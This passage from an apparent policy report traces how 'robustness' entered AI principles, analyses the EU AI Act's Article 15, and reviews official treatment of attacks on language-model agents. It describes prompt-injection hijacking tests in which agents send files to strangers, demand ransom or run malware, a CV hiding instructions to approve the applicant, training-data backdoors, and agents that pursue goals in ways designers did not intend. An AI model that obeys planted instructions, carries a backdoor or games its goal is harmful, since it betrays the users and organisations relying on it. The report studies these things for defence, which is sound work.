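Security specialists seem to have brought words such as "vulnerability" and "resilience" to the lists, and may also have supplied the missing section on attacks. But they later adopted "robustness" from the people who wrote the lists. ENISA took the word from the ethics group, and published its first catalog of threats to AI more than a year and a half after the group's final guidelines.

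### A word few people opposed

The last explanation is that "robustness" was measurable and offended nobody. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

Measurability probably does not explain why drafters chose robustness. If it did, they would likely have said how to measure it or at least named a test, but neither the EU draft's requirement nor the OECD principle sets a threshold. The EU group promised that its assessment list would include specific metrics. It originally planned to try the list on real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time. Robustness sounds more measurable than dignity or fairness, and researchers could measure it for a single model and a single kind of change. That may have appealed to engineers, but David Martinez pointed out in 2019 that nobody had useful metrics for a whole system.

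There is better evidence that nobody objected to the word "robustness". The EU group had to try to adopt its guidelines by consensus so that, as Smuha notes, no group of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissent, but none did. Smuha describes controversies over artificial general intelligence, machines that make moral judgments, a principle that AI should do good, and whether the text was too pessimistic or too optimistic, but none over robustness.

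Robustness probably became a standard requirement because groups with different aims could all support it. A consumer group wants products that do not fail, a company wants customers to believe that its products do not fail, and a security expert can read the same word as protection against hackers. Requiring robustness also commits nobody to a particular design, cost or test. The OECD had to satisfy more than 40 governments, some of which had little else in common in their approach to technology, so a word that each could interpret for itself must have been useful.

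Both bodies also wanted people to use more AI. The OECD called trustworthiness a key factor in AI adoption, and the EU group argued that trust would increase uptake and make European companies more competitive. A system that fails loses its users' trust whatever caused the failure, so it is natural to put every kind of failure under one requirement. NSCAI made a similar argument two years later.

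Agreement on the word "robustness" explains why it stayed in the drafts better than it explains why someone proposed it, since other inoffensive words, including "reliable" and "dependable", were available. The older engineering meaning explains the proposal, because it gave the drafters a familiar word for a problem they already wanted to cover.

### The Pentagon chose "reliable"

*Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reported that the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed five ethical principles for military AI on October 31, 2019, after 15 months of discussions and public meetings. The fourth principle was "Reliable". Eric Schmidt chaired both the Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

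According to the US Department of Defense, the Defense Innovation Board proposed that each AI system should have a well-defined domain of use, and that the military should test the system's "safety, security and robustness" within that domain throughout its life. The Board's *DIB AI Principles Primary Document* also named promoting AI safety, security and robustness as a wider aim.

The Pentagon formally adopted five AI ethics principles in 2020, according to American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. It kept the "Reliable" principle but changed the text under it, dropping the word "robustness". The new text, as copied on the blog Ethical Psychology, says that the Pentagon will test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of its AI within defined uses.

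Concern about attacks was probably not what put "robustness" on official lists. The Pentagon replaced the word with "effectiveness" even though it expects enemies to try to deceive its systems and was already paying for GARD. It could drop "robustness" because it kept "security", which in American government usage already covered attackers. "Effectiveness" is also closer to what a commander wants to know, which is whether the system does its job.

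The change may have been stylistic, and it removed little protection against attack. A more serious weakness is that both versions limit testing to a system's defined uses, whereas the OECD asks for systems that also work properly under foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. An enemy will look for conditions the designers did not plan for. Unless the Pentagon's definition of a drone's use includes someone trying to fool its camera, testers could fully comply with the principle without ever testing for that.

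### One word for accidents and attacks

There are good reasons to use "robustness" for both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. A passenger in a self-driving car needs it to stop at a stop sign whether snow or a sticker has hidden the sign. Some protections also work regardless of the cause, such as slowing the car whenever its camera data conflicts with its map. And an ethics guideline that mentions attacks under "robustness" may reach a product manager who would have left "security" to the IT department.

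The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Ethical principles*, guidance for parliaments that use AI, shows how to get these benefits without much confusion. It has a single principle of robustness and safety but divides it into resilience to failures and resilience to cyberattacks, so a parliament that follows it has to think about both.

When a policy text doesn't distinguish robustness to noise from robustness to attack, the problem appears first in testing. A developer can truthfully call a model robust even if, like the pneumonia classifier that Mouton and colleagues trained, it copes with noise but not with an attacker. Neither the EU draft nor the OECD principle offers a way to tell which kind of robustness a developer has tested.

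The rate of accidental errors is also almost no help in predicting how often an attacker can cause one. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 pictures a day and misreads one in 100,000. If the errors are accidents, it will make about one every 100 days, and its owner can decide whether that is acceptable. But an attacker who finds a picture it misreads, and can reproduce it reliably, can cause the error every day or every minute.

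A third difference is what developers should tell the public. If a system fails in fog, its developer should warn every user immediately. If a particular sticker makes it fail, a public warning also tells attackers which sticker to use, so Avin and Belfield wanted confidential reporting. The EU group warned more generally in its draft that transparency "can open the door to misuse". A rule requiring companies to disclose "robustness problems" would have to treat these two kinds of failure differently.

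Standards writers now have to decide which of these problems "robustness" covers. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, points developers to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, in its guide to robustness under the EU AI Act. The draft's title includes both accuracy and robustness. Article 15 of the Act requires both and lists cybersecurity as a separate requirement.

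## What does the EU AI Act require against attacks?

The EU AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organizations that develop them and put them on the market, to make those systems resilient to attack. Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It treats all of them as cybersecurity issues and uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors and faults. It sets no minimum strength of attack that a system must withstand. The technical standards meant to fill in the details are late, and partly because of this delay, lawmakers in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

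### Which systems the duty covers

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and toys. Neither annex covers an ordinary spam filter, the target of the first demonstrated attacks in 2004.

The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Article 15 therefore does not apply to the battlefield systems that worried DARPA, such as a drone that could mistake a tank for a school bus. If the police also use an army's system, the exclusion doesn't cover the police use.

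Article 15, the EU's main article on such attacks, does not apply directly to cars either. It therefore does not itself require a car to cope with an altered stop sign, the example officials have used to illustrate the danger since 2018. Cars belong to a group of products in Annex I for which the EU is supposed to add similar requirements to the sector's own laws later. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved machinery into the same group and required the Commission to have matching rules for it in force by August 2028.

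### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15* in the final text of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in all three throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness, and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it does not name cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

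Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers can achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs are used as inputs for later decisions.

Paragraph 5 requires the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", the provider's technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attacks that the Act names, along with "model flaws". A recital, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act, adds that providers should take account of the underlying computers and networks.

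### How the wording changed

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces how resilience to attack moved from robustness to cybersecurity in EU policy documents. The expert group's 2019 guidelines put it under technical robustness, and the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI still listed it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's April 2021 proposal was the first of these documents to assign it to cybersecurity.

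The negotiations that followed ended in a compromise in December 2023, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Lawmakers kept the division and expanded both parts of the text.

| Subject | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and faults | "Resilient" | "As resilient as possible", through technical and organizational measures |
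| What an attacker might alter | Use or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
| Named attacks | Data poisoning, adversarial examples | Also model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |
| What measures must do | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control |
| Benchmarks | Not mentioned | The Commission must encourage them |

The longer list of measures matters most in practice because no known defense stops every attack. Providers that can't prevent an attack must now plan to detect it and recover from it.

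The new paragraph on benchmarks also changed the numbering of Article 15. The rules on attacks were in paragraph 4 of the proposal and are in paragraph 5 of the Act, so a reader who follows an old reference to them will find the rules on errors instead. For example, *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 15.3 for resilience to errors, which is now in paragraph 4.

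Recital 27 still reflects the older approach by describing technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system. Recitals aren't binding, but courts often use them to interpret a law, and this one contradicts the article it is supposed to explain.

### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness in Article 15 as protection against problems caused unintentionally, and cybersecurity as protection against those caused deliberately. On this reading, paragraph 4 corresponds to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. They offer this as a simple guide, since both legal terms can also cover other things.

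The AI Act's line between robustness and cybersecurity does not match the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidents. Under the AI Act, a certificate issued under the 2019 law can show that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A provider could therefore hold a cybersecurity certificate that deals partly with what the AI Act calls robustness.

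Nolte and colleagues found several other gaps:

- Article 15 regulates whole systems, but most research tests models. They conclude that a provider should assess each component and then combine the results, though nobody has settled how.
- "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. It could mean programming errors, or any property of a model that an attacker can exploit.
- Paragraph 4 requires organizational measures as well as technical ones. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, although staff training and access rules are basic to cybersecurity.

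The Act also does not define "AI-specific" vulnerabilities, so Nolte and colleagues propose calling a vulnerability AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by a person. This test correctly excludes a stolen password, which would be just as useful to a thief after the replacement. It works less well for a job applicant who fills a résumé with hidden keywords. That trick can fool a simple keyword filter too, so it might not count as AI-specific, even though it is an obvious way to deceive a hiring tool.

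### What "appropriate" and "consistently" leave open

Nolte and colleagues interpret "appropriate" using other articles of the Act. Under Article 8, providers must consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires them to manage risks continuously but allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. A provider therefore does not have to stop every attack, but it does have to reassess its defenses as the state of the art changes.

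They also think the Act is stricter about errors than about attacks, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attackers. They suggest this is because providers have more control over errors than over what outsiders do. That explanation is reasonable, but the wording is weak evidence that the Act is stricter about errors. "As resilient as possible" can also be an allowance for what isn't possible, and the first sentence on attacks has no such allowance.

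"Consistently" is even harder to apply. Researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time. Suppose testers attack two systems every quarter. One gets 60%, 61%, 59% and 60% of its answers right, and the other 80%, 40%, 75% and 45%. Both average 60%, but the first is more consistent. A system that scored 10% every quarter would be more consistent than either, so the requirement means little without a minimum score.

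Attacks make this problem worse, because an unchanged model's score may drop sharply when someone publishes a stronger attack. The Act does not settle whether this means the model no longer performs consistently or only that the test has changed.

### "Robustness" in two later papers

Other writers on the Act have not adopted its division. Tamponi and colleagues treat adversarial and natural robustness as two branches of the robustness that Article 15 requires. They cite an international standard that lists adversarial data among the threats to robustness. This use of the word is normal in engineering, but it puts attacks under the wrong paragraph of the Act.

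Their main argument still holds. They point out that Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds, and that a claim of robustness is meaningless until the provider specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". "Of what" means the aspect of performance that must stay stable. In a video filter for children, for example, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one, so the tester should mainly check whether harmful videos get through. "To what" means the changes the system must withstand. Attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but perhaps not at all for a researcher's model of how a virus spreads.

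They doubt that one general standard can answer these questions for every kind of AI. They would add standards for particular fields and a shared, regularly updated collection of tests. This would help a small company that doesn't know which attacks to try, but the EU would have to produce many more standards when it is already struggling to finish the first few.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses "robustness" in both senses. It means stability under changing conditions when the paper discusses performance, and continuing to work as intended despite deliberate attempts at subversion when it discusses misuse. A footnote identifies the second sense as adversarial robustness. The meaning is clear in context, but a provider who applied the second definition to the Act would look for the relevant requirements in paragraph 4, which deals with backup systems instead.

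Whether an attack is labeled a cybersecurity or a robustness problem has practical consequences. The two subjects have separate draft standards, a cybersecurity certificate helps only with the cybersecurity requirements, and the Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models require cybersecurity but not robustness.

### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview. The company built it by training another firm's language model on past applications and employers' decisions. The software is high-risk under Annex III because employers will use it to select staff.

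The provider must first identify the risks, including misuse it can reasonably foresee. Applicants have an obvious motive to cheat. They are allowed to upload a résumé but not to tamper with the scoring, so they probably count as "unauthorised third parties" when they do. The Act does not prescribe particular tests, but the provider could organize its evidence like this:

| Problem | How it could arise | Possible evidence |
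|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An insider marks weak past applicants as good hires | Records of who changed the data; checks for odd labels |
| Model poisoning | The language model contains a backdoor | The supplier's documentation; tests of the model before use |
| Adversarial example | An applicant rewords or hides text to raise a score | Scores before and after such changes |
| Confidentiality attack | Someone queries the tool to learn who applied before | Measurements of how much it reveals; limits on queries |
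| Error or fault | A scanned résumé turns into garbled text | Accuracy on damaged files; a person who reads them instead |

The last row falls under paragraph 4 and the others under paragraph 5. If the tool keeps learning, paragraph 4 also requires the provider to address feedback loops. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so a tool that learns only from the applicants it selected may reinforce its mistakes. Nolte and colleagues note that a tool that has stopped learning can have related problems, which may fall under the general duty of accuracy.

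The provider chooses how to measure success, and that choice can hide the damage from an attack. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. The tool normally shortlists 40 of them, along with 20 unsuitable people, so it judges 970 applicants correctly and is 97% accurate. Then 60 more unsuitable applicants get onto the shortlist by hiding text in their résumés. Accuracy falls only to 91%, but the suitable share of the shortlist, which now has 120 names, drops from two-thirds to one-third. The provider could truthfully report a loss of six points while most of the employer's interviews go to unsuitable people. Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking" and want the standards to explain how to choose a measure.

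The provider must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for this. It must record its reasoning and test results in the technical documentation. It must also tell employers what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect and which foreseeable circumstances could lower them. The employer must take technical and organizational measures to use the tool as instructed.

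No outside body has to approve any of this before the tool goes on sale, because biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only Annex III uses that can currently require an outside assessor. The company that sells the hiring tool judges for itself whether its protection against attacks is "appropriate" and affixes the CE mark to declare compliance. It has to defend that judgment only if an authority later asks.

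### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them.

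Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The relevant recital mentions model theft, accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and ways around safety measures.

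Adversarial testing here is meant to find systemic risks, such as a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, whereas the tests of the hiring tool check whether small changes to an input produce a wrong answer. The Act also doesn't require these models to withstand accidental problems such as noisy data. Nolte and colleagues suspect that this omission came from the political negotiations, since the 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models.

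They also ask whether "adequate" protection is weaker than the "appropriate" protection required of high-risk systems. The English wording allows that reading, but the French, German, Spanish and Italian texts each use one word for both, so the difference probably means nothing.

A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that follow it define security goals based on foreseeable threats, control access, encrypt the model, guard against insiders, and have independent testers simulate attacks. They write that following the code gives a company a presumption of conformity with the Act, but according to a recital to the 2026 amendment, such codes don't grant that presumption, although companies may rely on an approved code to show that they comply. If the makers of the hiring tool built it on one of these models, they would still have to follow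 Article 15, and the model's developer would have to follow Article 55.

### The missing standards

In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's harmonised standards by April 30, 2025, but they missed the deadline. At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, an account by European trade unions.

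By then the two organizations had agreed on a faster procedure, aiming to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in its public consultation can skip the final vote. The committee will then deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. A weak test that a security researcher found in a draft could therefore remain in the first version that companies use.

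CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), or prEN 18282, is the draft standard that matters most for attacks. It was written to support Article 15(5) and came out in May 2026, along with a companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Germany's standards body, DIN, took comments on the cybersecurity draft until July 15.

The cybersecurity draft follows the Act closely. For each kind of attack, and for "model flaws", it has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. It also has sections on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, red teaming, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and how to decide whether a result is acceptable. Guidance on the last two would improve on ETSI's 2025 standard, which required systems to withstand attacks without specifying how strong an attacker to assume.

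The draft leaves providers considerable freedom, however. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure and justify it in the documentation. Organizational controls, which Nolte and colleagues had noted were missing from Article 15(5), appear in an annex of recommendations. The draft also defines an adversarial example as a "small perturbation" of an expected input, a restriction that NIST had dropped by 2025. A résumé with three paragraphs of hidden text hardly fits this definition, but the draft separately defines model evasion and prompt injection, which could cover it.

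The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will check each finished standard against the Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity only once it is cited.

### The postponement

The duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for products under Annex I a year later. Nine days before the first date, the EU published an amendment that postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. Lawmakers blamed the postponement on late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which they said had made compliance more expensive than expected.

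The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The company with the hiring tool could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling that design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless of this exemption.

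This kind of exemption is common in product law, but a classifier, unlike a toaster, can become more dangerous over time, because attackers have longer to study it and new attacks keep appearing. The exemption may also discourage repairs. If retraining a model to stop a new attack counts as a significant change in design, the provider must then meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, which it could avoid by leaving the weakness alone.

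## How do official documents treat attacks on language models and agents?

Most official documents treat attacks on language models as a new branch of adversarial machine learning, but the advice on defending against them has changed. Government specialists doubt that developers can make a language model reliably ignore an attacker's instructions, so they advise limiting what the rest of the system can do when the model follows them. In the US, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI, but the Pentagon has ordered its staff to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of release.

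### Why language needed new terms

The standard definition of adversarial robustness assumes a clean input, a correct label, and a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. These assumptions fit a photograph of a stop sign, but not an email written to hijack an AI assistant. The attacker writes the whole email, so there is no clean original. There is also no single correct label, because a request such as "deal with my inbox" has many acceptable results. Limiting the size of the change makes little sense either, because the user may never open the email, so the attacker has no need to be subtle.

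An altered image causes a classifier to misidentify what the image shows, whereas a hijacked assistant may read the attacker's sentence correctly and follow it, because instructions and data reach the assistant through the same channel. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, traces agent hijacking to an old security problem, the lack of a clear separation between instructions and data. It was written by staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.

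A successful attack on an agent can also do more damage than one on a classifier. A classifier only produces a label, and any harm depends on what a person or another program does with it. An agent can send messages, delete files or run programs itself. A hidden sentence that would make a chatbot give a silly answer might make an agent with access to a company's files send them to a stranger. Testers can't judge the danger from the model alone, because it depends on the tools the developer has connected.

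### Two official texts from 2023

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in August 2023 that prompt injection appeared to be a fundamental flaw in language models, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That November, NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published voluntary guidelines for secure AI development with agencies from 16 other countries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of those agencies, provides the full text. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies contributed to the guidelines.

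The agencies classified prompt injection as adversarial machine learning, alongside data poisoning. The US Department of Defense's National Security Agency, a cosigner, described it the same way. The agencies also broadened the older term to cover weaknesses in machine learning hardware, software, workflows and supply chains, many of which NIST leaves to ordinary cybersecurity.

They listed three possible effects of an attack: worse predictions, leaks of information about the model, and "allowing users to perform unauthorised actions". The first two were familiar. The third reflects what language models can do when connected to other software. Its wording fits a user who attacks the system directly, but it fits a hijacked email assistant less well, because there a stranger causes the unauthorized action and the user is the victim.

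The most useful advice for agents, one item in a long list, is that developers should restrict which actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files, and add other safeguards if necessary. The agencies mentioned adversarial training, the main defense for image classifiers, only as something to consider when choosing a model. They also wanted providers of AI components to take responsibility for security, since customers usually can't see enough of a component to judge the risk.

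The guidelines were partly out of date when they appeared. Their reading list recommended NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy, which NIST had withdrawn eight months earlier and which predated the term "prompt injection" by three years.

A month before the guidelines, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) officially defined "AI red-teaming" as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in cooperation with the developer. The flaws could include discriminatory outputs, unexpected behavior and the risk of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that, unlike the usual definitions, this one covered more than security and did not necessarily require an attack.

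The broad definition was useful because a model that gives dangerous advice to an ordinary user needs fixing even if nobody attacked it. But it also made a company's claim to have "red-teamed" its model less informative. A team could meet the definition by spending a month looking for offensive answers, without ever trying to hijack the model through a web page. The order also used "robust" loosely, asking for robust evaluations of AI systems rather than robust systems.

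President Trump revoked the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. US government testers have since used "red teaming" mostly in the narrower sense of trying to break a system.

### How US officials hijacked an agent

CAISI ran its hijacking tests in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each test, the agent comes across planted instructions while doing a legitimate task for its user, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

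The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organized a red-teaming exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for this model. The testers developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, to avoid just counting successes they had already found. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, although the testers had not designed them for those settings.

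The jump from 11% to 81% supports the advice that Carlini and colleagues gave about image classifiers in 2019, to test a defense against attackers who adapt to it. It also shows a drawback of GARD's rule that teams could use only published attacks, because this agent would have looked fairly secure under that rule.

CAISI found that an average success rate can hide the most serious risks. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five planted tasks. One task was to email the user's largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. It succeeded much less often than a task to send a harmless email, but would do far more damage. A third task, downloading and running a malicious program, succeeded often and would also have severe consequences.

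Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The effect can be much larger for attacks that rarely work. If an attack succeeds once in 100 tries and each try is independent, an attacker has a 22% chance of at least one success in 25 tries and a 63% chance in 100. Some of the tasks CAISI planted must have been much harder to trigger than others, because if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail.

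These percentages are for a model that Anthropic has long since replaced, but a larger public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, tested newer ones. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, at least one attack succeeded against every model.

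A model that failed once in thousands of attempts would meet the "at least one" criterion, and so would a model that failed half the time. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. NIST reports that success rates varied sharply and that more capable models were not always more secure. Some attacks worked on many models. Those that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true, so it makes sense for a tester with little time to start with attacks that have beaten more robust models.

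### Why Britain's NCSC doubts a complete fix

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by NCSC technical director David C, makes the most detailed official argument about prompt injection. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

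David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whether that came from the developer or a stranger. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritise their own instructions, or try to detect suspicious text. These methods make attacks harder, but the model itself still does not enforce the separation. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable.

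The argument explains why a low success rate for known attacks doesn't guarantee that new ones will fail. It concerns current language models, so it doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. It also doesn't set a minimum success rate for attackers, and training made the Claude model that CAISI tested much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor.

David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix such a program. If they can't make a language model impossible to trick, they have to decide what it may do when an attacker succeeds.

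He recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between two software developers. When a model processes text from someone, the system should reduce the model's privileges to that person's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's files, so a model reading that email should not be able to either. Ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment, should enforce the limit.

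The drawback of the rule is that people often want an agent because it can read outside material and act on it. If a company used an agent to pay invoices, applying the rule strictly would stop the agent from paying anything, because suppliers write the invoices. A more practical design would let it pay only accounts already on file, up to a fixed amount. A fake invoice could still cause a wrong payment to a real supplier, but the attacker could not redirect the money to a new account. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C suggests that the job may not be suitable for a language model.

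He also warns developers against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises them to record how the model uses its tools, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give early warning.

David C published his post on December 8, 2025, the day ETSI adopted its European standard, which requires developers to ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks. The post and the standard are compatible only if this requirement applies to the whole system, so that the software around the model must prevent serious harm even if an attacker fools the model.

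### Which older ideas still apply

Official documents kept much of the earlier vocabulary when their focus changed from images to language, but they dropped the terms that relied on a precise measure of how much an input had changed.

| Older concept | Use for language models and agents |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Still essential, but must include the agent's tools and everyone whose text it reads |
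| Adaptive attacker | Still the right test, as CAISI's results show |
| Transfer between models | Still happens, more easily from strong models to weak ones |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Still apply, with much larger training sets |
| Limit on the size of a change | No accepted equivalent for free text |
| Robust accuracy | Testers mostly report how often attacks succeed, ideally for each harmful action |
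| Proof that no allowed change alters the answer | Hard to state without a size limit; rules on permitted actions are easier to check |

Of the older attacks, poisoning carried over most directly to language models, but researchers have had to measure it differently. In 2020, Shipp and colleagues wanted researchers to compare attacks by the share of training data that the attacker corrupts. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on backdoors in AI that governments use, cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the number needed stays roughly constant, the share shrinks as training sets grow, and a limit on the share is no longer of much use to a defender.

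Poisoned documents also become harder to find by inspection as the dataset grows. If 250 are hidden among a billion documents and an auditor reads a million chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 22%. With the same 250 among ten billion, the chance drops to about 2.5%. The auditor would also have to recognize the document as malicious.

In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) combined old and new concerns. CAISI asked developers and security researchers how they protect agents whose actions have lasting effects outside the agent itself. It accepted comments until March 9 and left out ordinary chatbots. It divided the risks that come from the models themselves into three groups:

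- attacks through data, including poisoning and indirect prompt injection
- models in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor
- models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, for example by meeting a goal in a way its designers didn't intend

The last group includes failures that no attacker caused, which NIST's own taxonomy of attacks excludes. Including them is practical because a database owner needs the same access limits and backups whether an agent deletes the database by misunderstanding its task or by obeying an attacker. Investigators still need to know the cause, because only an attacker will change tactics and try again.

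International bodies have also adopted the new terms. In May 2026, the OECD's AI policy site published an article by de Rivoire, Butts and colleagues (2026) that discusses prompt injection, agents and model poisoning together as AI security problems. They call for shared foundations for secure use of AI, but the article doesn't change the OECD's principles, which name none of these attacks.

### US policy since 2025

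The US government has addressed AI security in several texts with very different legal force.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | July 23, 2025 | White House policy; recommends actions to agencies |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, sections 1512 and 1513 | December 18, 2025 | Law |
| Pentagon AI Acceleration Strategy | January 2026 | Department policy |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | Orders to agencies; voluntary for AI developers |
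| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | June 5, 2026 | Presidential directive |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | October 2026 | Proposed Senate bill |

The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends a DARPA-led program on adversarial robustness and on how to understand and control models. GARD had ended the year before, and SABER, DARPA's newer red-team program, excludes language models. The White House's main reason for the proposed program was that advanced models are hard to predict, which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. JASON made a similar argument in 2017.

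In the plan's security passages, the White House named data poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks, but not prompt injection, which US agencies had named in the 2023 guidelines. It also described privacy attacks as inputs that put a system's performance at risk, although their purpose is to extract information. The White House asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center for sharing information about threats to AI. Banerjee and Aarne were still recommending such a center in 2026, which suggests it was not yet operating.

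The plan also told CAISI to look for security weaknesses in AI from rival countries. CAISI later tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on them were easier to hijack than agents built on leading American models. The attacks tricked the DeepSeek agents into sending fraudulent emails, running malicious software and giving away users' passwords.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1512 of the act requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses. The policy must address risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access, and must build on existing cybersecurity rules. GovWin IQ's guide for contractors, *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, reports that the Pentagon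 had 180 days to do this, which put the deadline in mid-June 2026.

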